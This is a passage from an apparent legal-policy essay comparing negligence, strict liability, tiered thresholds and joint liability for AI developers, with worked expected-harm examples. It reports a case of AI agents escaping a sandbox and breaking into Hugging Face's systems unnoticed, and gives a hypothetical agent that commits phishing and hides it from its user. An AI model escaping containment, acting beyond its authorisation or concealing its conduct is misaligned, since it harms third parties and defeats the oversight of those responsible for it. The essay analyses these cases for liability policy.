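The computation harbour is the one real uncertainty. The highest limits that Appendix C allows are 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for operation. The number of agents would probably not have broken the second limit. If the model had a trillion active parameters, it would need about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, and 1,200 agents producing 100 tokens a second each would use:

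1,200 × 100 × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

That is about a fortieth of the limit, so the answer would depend on training. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the internal model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An agency that had collected OpenAI's estimates in advance would know whether it did.

The 2024 bill from the Center for AI Policy would very likely have classed OpenAI's internal model as high-concern, because that level includes any system at or very near the frontier. OpenAI would have needed a permit to train it, and according to thezvi, the agency would consider protection against the model escaping during training as one factor. The classification might not have changed the liability rule, but if OpenAI had promised containment in its permit application, that promise would have been useful evidence for Hugging Face.

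A court classifying the models would probably also find them autonomous, since OpenAI did not notice what they were doing. Establishing the other properties would take more evidence, and OpenAI has most of it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed the company in September. According to Stanciuc's description of his complaint, OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The court would also have to decide whether to judge the models with their normal safeguards or with the reduced ones that OpenAI used in the test. Appendix C supports using the reduced ones, because it covers what a system can do after modest modification.

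Under the ARCH Act, existing law would almost certainly apply. LawAI reports no physical damage and concludes that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The ARCH Act's definition is different, though, and includes any asset whose disruption would be debilitating to a state's economic stability or safety. California could argue that Hugging Face is such an asset, but it would also have to show a significant disruption, and a break-in may not count as one. Adding up incidents over 12 months might help a little, because OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But those incidents would have to total more than $1 billion in property damage, and it is unclear whether the cost of investigating a breach counts as property damage.

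If the harm had been large enough, the parties would then have argued about the word "release". The Act declares "the development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, and OpenAI could say that it never released the internal model. OpenAI would probably lose that argument, because the Act's next subsection makes a developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes and does not mention release.

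The courts are now applying existing law. Hugging Face's losses seem to be mainly financial, which negligence law covers poorly. Bonta's suit, filed in November 2026, instead alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and asks for an injunction and fines of $2,500 per violation. In September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued under California's unfair-competition and computer-access laws. The group alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that people at the company knew or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Knowledge is hard to prove if the company found out days later. However, a 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

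### Jumps in liability at a boundary

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and injured people could prove negligence in one in five such accidents. The developer's expected liability is $4 million a year under negligence and $20 million under strict liability. If strict liability starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a company planning a training run of 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP can cut its expected liability by $16 million a year by shortening the run by 2%, with almost no benefit to the public.

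The boundary can also encourage developers to do something worse than what the law penalises. LawAI has pointed out that if Congress penalised companies for letting others steal their model weights but didn't restrict open release, some might publish the weights to avoid liability, because public weights can't be stolen.

A middle tier makes the jump in liability smaller. If a developer just below the boundary were presumed negligent, and could disprove carelessness half the time, its expected liability would be $10 million. The single jump of $16 million would become two, of $6 million and $10 million. Aguirre would answer that a jump is useful if the boundary tracks how dangerous models are, because it rewards safer designs. That argument supports a boundary based on his three properties, but gives little support to a computation limit.

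A harm threshold hardly distorts how developers design models, because they can't control whether an accident kills 99 people or 100. A developer's expected liability therefore rises smoothly with the chance of a catastrophe.

### Reasons not to look

If a high test score moves a model into a stricter tier, the developer has a reason to test less or to test badly. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a developer could stay below the 80% benchmark score by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already creates a similar incentive. Large developers must summarize for the state any assessments they make of the risks from internal use, and LawAI observes that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

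The best way to discourage developers from avoiding tests is to put them in a weaker legal position if they don't test. Under Appendix C, a developer that hasn't tested its model can't write a convincing safety case, and without one it can claim only the computation harbour. Independent auditors would still need to check how hard the developer tried, because a company can run many tests and choose easy ones. Under the ARCH Act, developers have less to gain from avoiding tests, since the damage is evidence of what the model could do. But somebody has to trace the damage to the model, which is harder when a company monitors its agents poorly. LawAI recommends a legal duty to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, partly to discourage wilful blindness.

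### Models that change

A model's abilities can grow after its developer has classified it. A customer may train it further, or connect it to software that lets it work for days without supervision. The 2024 bill addresses this by requiring repeat permit applications and having the agency review its thresholds every year. But the bill's grandfather clause for existing systems might exempt some older models, even if people later found dangerous uses for them.

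The Future of Life Institute's two 2026 bills treat later changes to a model in opposite ways. Under the ARCH Act, the original developer remains in the chain of responsibility after someone else fine-tunes its model, unless its contribution was too remote. If it published the weights, it is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The companion product liability bill does not treat the developer as the manufacturer if a third party has substantially altered the model. In the plant case, a small software company had trained the model further. If that counted as a substantial alteration, the residents could lose their product liability claim against the developer but still win under the ARCH Act.

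Better training methods create the same problem more slowly, by letting companies build equally capable models with less computation. LawAI therefore recommends attaching reporting duties to the developer, so that they cover all its foundation models, however small. The ARCH Act's text takes this approach to liability, since a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP brings the developer's smaller models under the Act too. But the Future of Life Institute's own summary describes the threshold as applying to the model. A state that drafted its law from the summary would exempt a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if OpenAI had built it. Neither version covers a new developer that builds a frontier model without a training run above the threshold.

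### Ninety-nine deaths

The ARCH Act doesn't add different kinds of harm together to reach a threshold. An accident that killed 99 people, seriously injured 499 others and destroyed $900 million of property would still be governed by existing law, as long as it did not significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The Act's 12-month count also means that a later accident can change the rule for people already in court. If a developer's models caused 60 deaths in March and 50 in November, the November accident would give the families of those killed in March a strict liability claim. If the second accident came 13 months after the first, neither group of families would have one.

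The Future of Life Institute's best reply is that nobody loses an existing claim, so the families of 99 victims would be no worse off than they are today. The companion bill would also help them if the model was defective. This answers the charge that the Act abandons these families, but it does not explain why they should have to prove carelessness after 99 deaths but not after 100, when the evidence is equally hidden from them in both cases.

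Lowering the harm threshold would help more people, but harms just below the new threshold would still be excluded. California's law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require reports at 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but only for events outside structured testing. That exception could exclude the Hugging Face intrusion too.

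Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A hacking incident would trigger liability regardless of the model's size or tier. The bill would address the Hugging Face case much more directly than the ARCH Act would, but a legislature that took this approach would need a separate rule for each kind of harm.

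An Illinois bill uses almost the same numbers as the ARCH Act for the opposite purpose. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would limit liability for harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, for developers who had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Because the limit would apply only to harms on that scale, victims' families could be in a better legal position after 99 deaths than after 100.

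## Moving from negligence to strict liability

In theory, moving from negligence to strict liability changes which models a company releases more than how carefully it builds each one.

### What reasonable care leaves over

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care to a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while nobody was aboard, and his court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on it. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

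B < P × L

If a precaution only reduces the risk, the right-hand side of Hand's formula is the expected harm it prevents. Courts also consider what other companies do, but that doesn't settle whether a company was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* recounts a 1932 case, also decided by Hand, in which the court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly had none. An AI developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its competitors skip the same test.

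Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, which makes the expected harm $100 million. Better testing and monitoring would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 0.04%, reducing the expected harm to $40 million. The developer can prevent $60 million of expected harm for $20 million, so under the Hand test it is negligent if it doesn't. Spending another $50 million would cut the chance to 0.01% but prevent only $30 million more of expected harm, so the test doesn't require it. A strictly liable developer wouldn't spend the money either, because paying the expected $30 million is cheaper. If courts apply the test accurately, both rules lead to the same precautions.

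The rules differ over the $40 million that remains. Under negligence it stays with the public, and under strict liability it moves to the developer. If the release would earn $30 million after the cost of precautions, a developer under negligence goes ahead and expects to keep all of it. A strictly liable developer expects to lose $10 million and holds the model back. (This assumes a developer that could pay $100 billion. One that couldn't would count only what it has to lose.)

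The economist Steven Shavell published the general result in 1980, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Let s be the number of releases, U(s) their total value, x the spending on care for each release, and h(x) the expected harm that remains from each. Society does best when this is as large as possible:

U(s) − s × (x + h(x))

Both rules lead the company to choose the level of care that makes x + h(x) smallest. But when it decides whether to make another release, a company under negligence counts only x as a cost, while a strictly liable company counts x + h(x). Suppose four planned releases would earn $90 million, $60 million, $30 million and $10 million after precautions, and each would still cause $40 million of expected harm. Under negligence the company makes all four, which earn $190 million and cause $160 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it makes only the first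 two, which earn $150 million and cause $80 million of expected harm, leaving society $40 million better off than under negligence.

Shavell's result holds when only the injurer can affect the risk. If victims can reduce it too, strict liability may give them too little reason to, because they expect compensation either way. The economic case for strict liability is therefore stronger when the victims are bystanders than when they are users. People who live near a chemical plant can do almost nothing to reduce the risk from an AI model, while a customer who lets an AI agent run unsupervised for a week could reduce it by supervising the agent.

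### Could a jury condemn the release itself?

Negligence would give the same result as strict liability in the $30 million example if a jury could find the release itself careless. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that courts would consider so broad a question. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases to similarly consider whether the company used established safety practices, and not whether it should have built such a system at all.

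A narrow inquiry can also miss precautions. Suppose that delaying the release for six months of safety research would cost $5 million and cut the remaining risk from 0.04% to 0.02%, reducing expected harm by $20 million. The Hand test requires the delay, but a court that looks only at established practices may never consider it. A strictly liable developer has reason to find this precaution on its own. After the delay, the release earns $25 million and carries $20 million of expected harm, so strict liability leads to a safer release rather than no release.

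Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence. He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care, and courts have treated other dangerous choices this way. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI cases in which the developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour, and found none. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

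He is persuasive about what courts are allowed to do, but we don't know how often they would do it. We can't infer that from the absence of that defence so far, since a developer with a decent testing record has no need to try it. Judging the release in the example correctly would also be hard, because a jury would need to estimate a 0.04% risk, the harm if it happened, and the model's total value to everyone. Under strict liability, no one in court has to make those estimates, because the developer makes them privately and pays if it is too optimistic.

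### Benefits the developer can't charge for

Negligence would have one advantage over strict liability if the jury weighed the release accurately, because the jury could count benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The table adds such benefits to the $30 million release.

| Benefit to others | Net gain to society | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −$10 million | Released, wrongly | Withheld, rightly |
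| $5 million | −$5 million | Released, wrongly | Withheld, rightly |
| $50 million | +$40 million | Released, rightly | Withheld, wrongly |

The developer's ideal charge is the remaining risk minus the outside benefit. Under negligence the charge is zero, and under strict liability it is $40 million, the full remaining risk. Strict liability is closer to the ideal if the outside benefit is below $20 million, half of the remaining risk, and negligence is closer if it is above that. A high tier doesn't determine which rule is closer for a given model, because the models that could do the most harm may also do the most good for people who never pay for them.

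On this view, negligence gives a careful developer a hidden subsidy equal to the risk that remains despite its care. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, makes a similar complaint about the law in general. It argues that once judges treat strict liability as a policy tool, they can classify the activities they favour as ordinary and subsidise them with a lenient negligence rule.

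Ramakrishnan thinks the benefits a developer doesn't capture are a powerful objection to strict liability, and a stronger one for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. He notes that liability also affects which markets a company enters and which questions its model answers. Suppose an answer about safe doses of a common medicine earns the developer one cent, carries two cents of expected harm and is worth 20 cents to the person asking. A strictly liable developer would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, giving the answer is reasonable, so the developer has no such incentive, provided courts judge accurately and cheaply.

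One reply to this comes from an English case of 1880 about a dangerous machine, in which the judge said that the machine ought to be suppressed if its owner couldn't pay for the damage out of the profits. Weil's answer is less severe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes. Shavell has also recommended combining strict liability with subsidies. But a general subsidy doesn't solve the problem of the medicine question. A developer that receives $50 million for releasing the model keeps the money whether or not the model answers, and refusing still saves the developer a cent. Only a subsidy for particular answers would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run one.

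There is little evidence on how much strict liability would slow innovation. Weil thinks the fear is overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, opposes the rule but agrees that this fear is overstated, since its authors had never heard of a company that stopped an activity for fear of strict liability. Ramakrishnan's example of vaccines is a likely counterexample. Liability, including strict product liability, probably drove some vaccines off the market, and research and supply recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers. Vaccines are an unusually good case for his argument, though, because much of their benefit goes to people who never buy them.

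### Shifting the burden of proof

A presumption of negligence addresses a different weakness: the Hand test deters a developer only if victims can prove the developer failed it.

In the earlier example, the precautions cost $20 million, and a developer that skips them leaves the expected harm at $100 million. If victims can prove the lapse after one accident in ten, the developer's expected payments are $10 million, so skipping the precautions is cheaper than taking them. Under negligence, taking them is cheaper only if victims can prove the lapse more than one time in five. Under a presumption of negligence, the developer would have to prove that it took care. If it skipped the precautions and fails to prove this nine times in ten, its expected payments are $90 million.

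A developer that took the precautions faces much less liability. If it can prove its care nine times in ten, it pays an expected $4 million of the remaining $40 million, and still goes ahead with the $30 million release. The presumption helps victims who can't see inside the laboratory and gives developers a reason to keep good records, but it leaves most of the remaining risk with the public.

The trigger for the presumption also matters. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 recommendations, the trigger is the amount of computation used in training, which is not evidence of carelessness. In Ramakrishnan's proposal, it is the model's behaviour. He reasons that if a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the developer probably either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Such behaviour is evidence of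 the developer's fault, and the evidence is just as strong when the model is small.

Some scholars object to strict liability because requiring victims to prove fault benefits the public. To prove it, victims' lawyers uncover internal documents, which can damage a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan takes the point seriously but isn't convinced. Victims' lawyers will look for those documents anyway, since proof of outrageous conduct can bring punitive damages. He also thinks it unfair to make a person with a strong claim bear the burden of educating the public.

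The forum post also argues for a reversed burden of proof over strict liability, citing suits against airlines as a precedent. Airlines are subject to both rules. Under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers international flights, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a fixed sum. Above that sum, it can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent. This is tiered liability, but the stricter rule applies to the smaller loss, which is the opposite of the AI proposals.

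### Is frontier training abnormally dangerous?

Without a new statute, strict liability for frontier AI would depend on courts classifying its development as abnormally dangerous. Courts usually start from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of American law. The 1977 test for abnormally dangerous activities has six factors: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. The 2010 version requires both that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

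Weil argues that frontier AI clearly meets the condition on common usage, because training and deploying it takes enormous computing resources. He thinks the real issue is whether the risk stays high despite reasonable care. (He was replying to the forum post, which he said misrepresented him as accepting that AI was very unlikely to qualify.) In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that current science can't predict or prevent, so a court may find no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If that is true of a large share of the risk, frontier AI resembles blasting.

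Ramakrishnan expects the argument from common usage to weaken as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with dangerous abilities. Whether it does depends on how a court describes the activity. Using a capable model is already common, but only a handful of companies train models at the frontier, and that could remain true for years even if cheaper models later catch up with today's best.

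The phrase "everyone involved" creates a bigger difficulty. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen isn't taking reasonable care, so this kind of risk might disappear if everyone were careful. Similarly, according to Ramakrishnan, courts have refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable because the danger comes from improper use and not from the sale itself. The doctrine is therefore a much better fit for accidents that a model causes on its own, such as an agent escaping from a laboratory, than for deliberate misuse, as in the chemical plant case.

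The forum post rejects the comparison for a different reason. It argues that blasting and wild animals had already hurt people when courts imposed strict liability for both, and that experts and the public agreed about the danger, but that neither was true of advanced AI. The Hugging Face intrusion has since made the risk of losing control less hypothetical, but nobody was physically injured, and one intrusion doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

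Legislatures can avoid these problems by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as the ARCH Act would, but they then have to specify which models they mean. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can attack infrastructure on its own, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to separate them is by how much harm each is likely to do, which a negligence court would weigh anyway. He adds that a dangerous ability can be worth releasing if it helps defenders more than attackers. A fixed tier gives up the flexibility to weigh such benefits case by case, but it lets developers know their legal position before anyone sues.

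### Gaps at the top tier

Some critics who take catastrophic AI risk seriously also oppose strict liability. The forum post argues that it has fatal gaps for highly capable systems. Strict criminal liability would add little against malicious users, whom prosecutors can already charge, and would be harsh on developers who honestly believed their model was safe. Strict civil liability may not stop companies from building something lucrative. The post also argues that imposing demanding legal duties could produce just as much care, and that judges would probably bring fault back under another name, as they have by requiring a defect in product liability cases.

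They also consider it unfair to hold a developer liable regardless of its precautions, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. One commenter replied that not knowing how to make AI models safe is a reason not to build them. Another pointed out that every rule leaves somebody with an undeserved loss. This commenter added that for small and moderate harms, the realistic alternative to strict liability is often immunity, presumably because proving fault can cost more than the claim is worth. I agree with the commenters on fairness, because a bystander has even less control over the model than its developer does.

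Ramakrishnan identifies a more serious gap. A developer can run a model on its own servers, where it keeps logs, or publish the weights. If somebody uses the published weights in a cyberattack, the victims may never find out which model was involved, so strict liability gives the developer a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. Negligence gives it the same reason, but a court could also find that the release was careless. A strict rule needs some other way to deal with untraceable harm, such as requiring developers to keep logs or limiting the publication of weights.

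### Rhode Island's standard of human conduct

Rhode Island legislators have proposed a narrower kind of strict liability. Senator Victoria Gu told What's Up Newp (2025) that the 2025 legislation concerned accidental harm, where an AI system does something its user never intended. The House version, H5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, along with many modified copies of them.

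An injured person who wasn't using the model would have to prove that it caused the injury through behaviour that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this behaviour or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer would then be liable however careful it had been. Its liability is strict even though the model's behaviour is judged by a fault standard, much as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness without being careless itself.

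Weil, who helped design the Senate version, S0358, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under existing law, the victims would need to find a specific precaution that the developer failed to take. Under S0358, they would only have to show that a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and that the user and any intermediaries were innocent. Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, so the bill lets a court presume that the model had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a human.

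According to Weil and a summary from LegiPlex (2025), S0358 has the same basic standard as H5224. The two bills differ more from their 2026 successor, H8052 (*An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), than from each other.

| | H5224 (2025) | H8052 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus many modified copies | Any AI system |
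| Who can sue | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| User and intermediaries | Did not intend the conduct and could not reasonably have anticipated it | Did not intend it or cause it by negligence |
| If the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job | Developer escapes strict liability | Developer escapes all liability |

The defence in the last row could leave some victims worse off than they are today. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an untested medical model, and it makes a mistake that a competent doctor might also have made. Under H5224 the patient could still sue for ordinary negligence over the lack of testing, but H8052 would give the developer an absolute defence to that claim too. The defence addresses one of Ramakrishnan's concerns, that strict liability would punish developers when a model makes a plausible but wrong diagnosis, but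 it goes further than that concern requires. H8052 also uses the term "covered model" in this defence without defining it.

Neither version would help the neighbours of the chemical plant, because the technician intended the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If a court decided that OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the break-in, H5224's strict rule would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence. In the earlier release example, if half of the $40 million of remaining risk comes from deliberate misuse, these limits leave the developer responsible for only $20 million, so the $30 million release goes ahead.

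H5224 also has a gap between its definitions of a covered model and a derivative. A modified copy counts as a new covered model if the modification cost more than $10 million and used enough computation, and as a derivative if it cost no more than $1 million. A copy fine-tuned for $5 million seems to meet neither definition, unless the company also combines the model with other software, which the bill treats as a separate kind of derivative.

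None of these bills appears to have become law. LegiScan's *RI S0358* (2025) records the Senate bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee in February 2025. H8052 would add a section with the same number as H5224's, which suggests the 2025 attempt failed. FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) lists only the new bill's introduction and referral to committee on 27 February 2026.

### A federal bill without tiers

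The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would apply to nearly all AI systems, whatever their size. An injured person could win by proving a careless design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product. The bill would also make the developer strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

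How strict the last claim is depends on what counts as a defect. In a claim over careless design, the injured person must show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill doesn't repeat this requirement for the strict claim. Read literally, that makes the strict claim easier to prove, so a good lawyer would bring it first. But a court might well decide that Congress didn't mean to let injured people avoid the requirement so easily.

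In other respects the bill favours victims more clearly. It defines a system's design to include unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer would struggle to argue that a dangerous ability wasn't part of the product. It lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident, which resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. It covers financial and emotional harm as well as physical injury. In the plant case, the residents could argue that the technician's misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which is enough under the strict claim. Like ordinary product liability, the strict claim probably wouldn't cover a purely internal model.

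Durbin introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) records the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as introduced. The state laws that have passed are narrower. Ramakrishnan lists a California law that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. None of these laws makes a frontier developer strictly liable for a catastrophe.

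### Proving fault in the chatbot lawsuits

The first major lawsuits over AI chatbots suggest that some victims can find substantial evidence of carelessness. The case for going beyond negligence would be much stronger if they never could. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, their complaint alleges that the company moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google release by one day, squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week, and launched after its chief executive overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Several later suits make similar allegations. OpenAI replied that the model had passed thorough testing.

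These allegations are unproven. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims in 2025 and treated the chatbot as a product. That decision let the case continue but didn't establish that the company was careless. By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle that case and four related ones, so there will be no verdict on the company's conduct.

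The chatbot cases are also easier than a catastrophe would be in one way, because the families usually know which model was involved and can read the conversations. The neighbours of the ruptured plant would start with much less information. But the claimants for 620 dead and injured people could together afford a more thorough investigation than one family could, and a disaster on that scale would probably bring a public inquiry.

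Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. OpenAI says that Raine had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT. Under negligence, his family must connect his death to both the model and OpenAI's carelessness, for example by showing that more testing would have led the company to fix the problem. Weil considers this second link a major weakness of negligence, because nobody can trace it through a model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove the second link but would still have to connect the death to the model.

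Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the second link when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the judge ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would be less generous to victims who offered no evidence of carelessness. If he is right, lawyers would still look for such evidence under strict liability, which would then save less time and money than its supporters expect.

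### Toxic spills as a test

The closest real-world test of strict liability comes from pollution. The federal Superfund law of 1980 made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst hazardous waste sites in the United States. States then passed their own laws for less serious sites. In 1987, 27 states used strict liability, and by 1995, 40 did, while the others relied on negligence. The economists Anna Alberini and David Austin used this variation to study whether strict liability reduced accidental spills.

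*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998), an early study, found that states that adopted strict liability already had more spills than states with similar industry, and still had more after adopting it. This doesn't show that the rule caused spills, because states with a serious pollution problem may have been more likely to adopt a tough law.

Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the severity of spills in each state from 1987 to 1995, taking into account the state's manufacturing and hazardous waste. Their simpler statistical models didn't show that strict liability helped. When they also modelled each state's decision to adopt it, they found that states with worse spills were more likely to do so, and that spills then became less severe as a result. Austin and Alberini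 (2001), a later version of the paper, found that strict liability also made spills less frequent.

These studies are moderate evidence that strict liability reduces accidents. The benefit appears only in models that account for states' choices to adopt it, so the finding depends on whether the models describe those choices correctly. The three studies also share two authors and largely the same approach, which makes them closer to one result than three. They may still understate the effect, because federal law already imposed strict liability at the worst sites throughout the period, and the comparison captures only what the state laws added.

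The results also varied with company size, and they fit a pattern in which larger firms respond to strict liability by leaving risky work to smaller firms, which have less to lose. Alberini and Austin describe an extreme example from the 1970s. Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two former Allied employees. After regulators found severe contamination, they fined the small company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32.

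A frontier developer can't easily hand a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to a company like that, but it could license a finished model to a small firm that runs the riskiest applications. H5224 would limit what the developer gains from this, because the developer would stay liable for the model's accidents unless the small firm intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. But that exception gives the developer a reason to warn its licensees about every danger it can think of, so that they can't later call an accident unforeseeable.

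## Joint and several liability among developers

Several companies have usually contributed to an AI system by the time it causes harm. One may train a base model, another fine-tune it for a particular trade, and a third sell it in a product that somebody then misuses. In the chemical plant case, the residents could sue the developer, the small software company, the plant and the technician. Product liability suits often have several defendants. In the 75 largest American counties in 1992, 43% had three or more and only 32% had one, according to federal figures in Carvell, Currie and MacLeod's *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2009).

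Arnold (2023, *AI Insight Forum*) told the US Senate on LawAI's behalf that victims may sue smaller companies first because those companies are closest to the accident. These companies often have the least money and the least power to prevent harm. Joint and several liability lets victims collect from whichever responsible company can pay.

### When one developer can't pay

Suppose a model shuts down a regional power grid in winter, killing and injuring hundreds of people and causing $3 billion of harm. Ash trained the base model, Birch trained it further to work for days without supervision, and Cedar adapted it to manage electrical networks. A court attributes 60% of the harm to Ash, 30% to Birch and 10% to Cedar. Ash is insolvent and pays nothing.

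If each developer owes only its own share, Birch pays $900 million and Cedar pays $300 million. The victims recover $1.2 billion and bear the other $1.8 billion themselves. Under joint and several liability, they can demand the full $3 billion from Birch, from Cedar, or partly from each. If the law then divides Ash's share between the other two in proportion to their own, the final bills are:

Birch: 30/40 × $3 billion = $2.25 billion

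Cedar: 10/40 × $3 billion = $0.75 billion

Each pays two and a half times its own share. If the victims collect everything from Cedar, Cedar must seek $2.25 billion from Birch through a claim for contribution. The time limit for that claim generally starts when Cedar pays, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey last updated in June 2026. Cedar could therefore sue Birch after the victims' deadline for doing so had passed. Alabama generally allows no contribution between wrongdoers, so Cedar could bear the entire loss there.

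### How American states have limited the rule

Joint and several liability is the traditional rule in common-law countries. Most American states began to limit it in the second half of the 1980s, after liability insurance premiums rose steeply. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count seven states that still apply it in full, including Rhode Island, where legislators have proposed strict liability for AI. Another 14 make each defendant pay only its own share, and 29 use something in between.

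The table applies some of these rules to the power grid case. The California row assumes that half of the loss is non-economic, such as pain and suffering. The details of the Texas, California and Oregon rules come from *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of reforms by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns against the traditional rule.

| Rule | Birch pays | Cedar pays | Victims bear |
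| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own share only | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Whole loss only for a defendant with about half the responsibility or more, as in Texas | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Whole loss for economic harm, own share for the rest, as in California | $1.575 billion | $0.525 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Unpaid share reallocated, but a defendant below 20% pays at most double its own share, as in Oregon's 1995 law | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion | Nothing |
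| Unpaid share reallocated in proportion, without a cap | $2.25 billion | $0.75 billion | Nothing |

A threshold like the one in Texas protects victims if a minor contributor goes bankrupt, because the main contributor must pay the minor one's share, but it doesn't help them here because the main contributor is bankrupt.

Several states that limited joint and several liability kept it for pollution. ATRA lists exceptions for toxic or hazardous substances in Arizona, Montana, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York and Pennsylvania. A legislature that wanted joint liability for dangerous AI models could therefore add a similar exception without changing its general rule. Texas moved the other way in 2003, when it raised the share of fault that triggers joint liability in toxic cases from 15% to 50%.

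### The ARCH Act's chain of development

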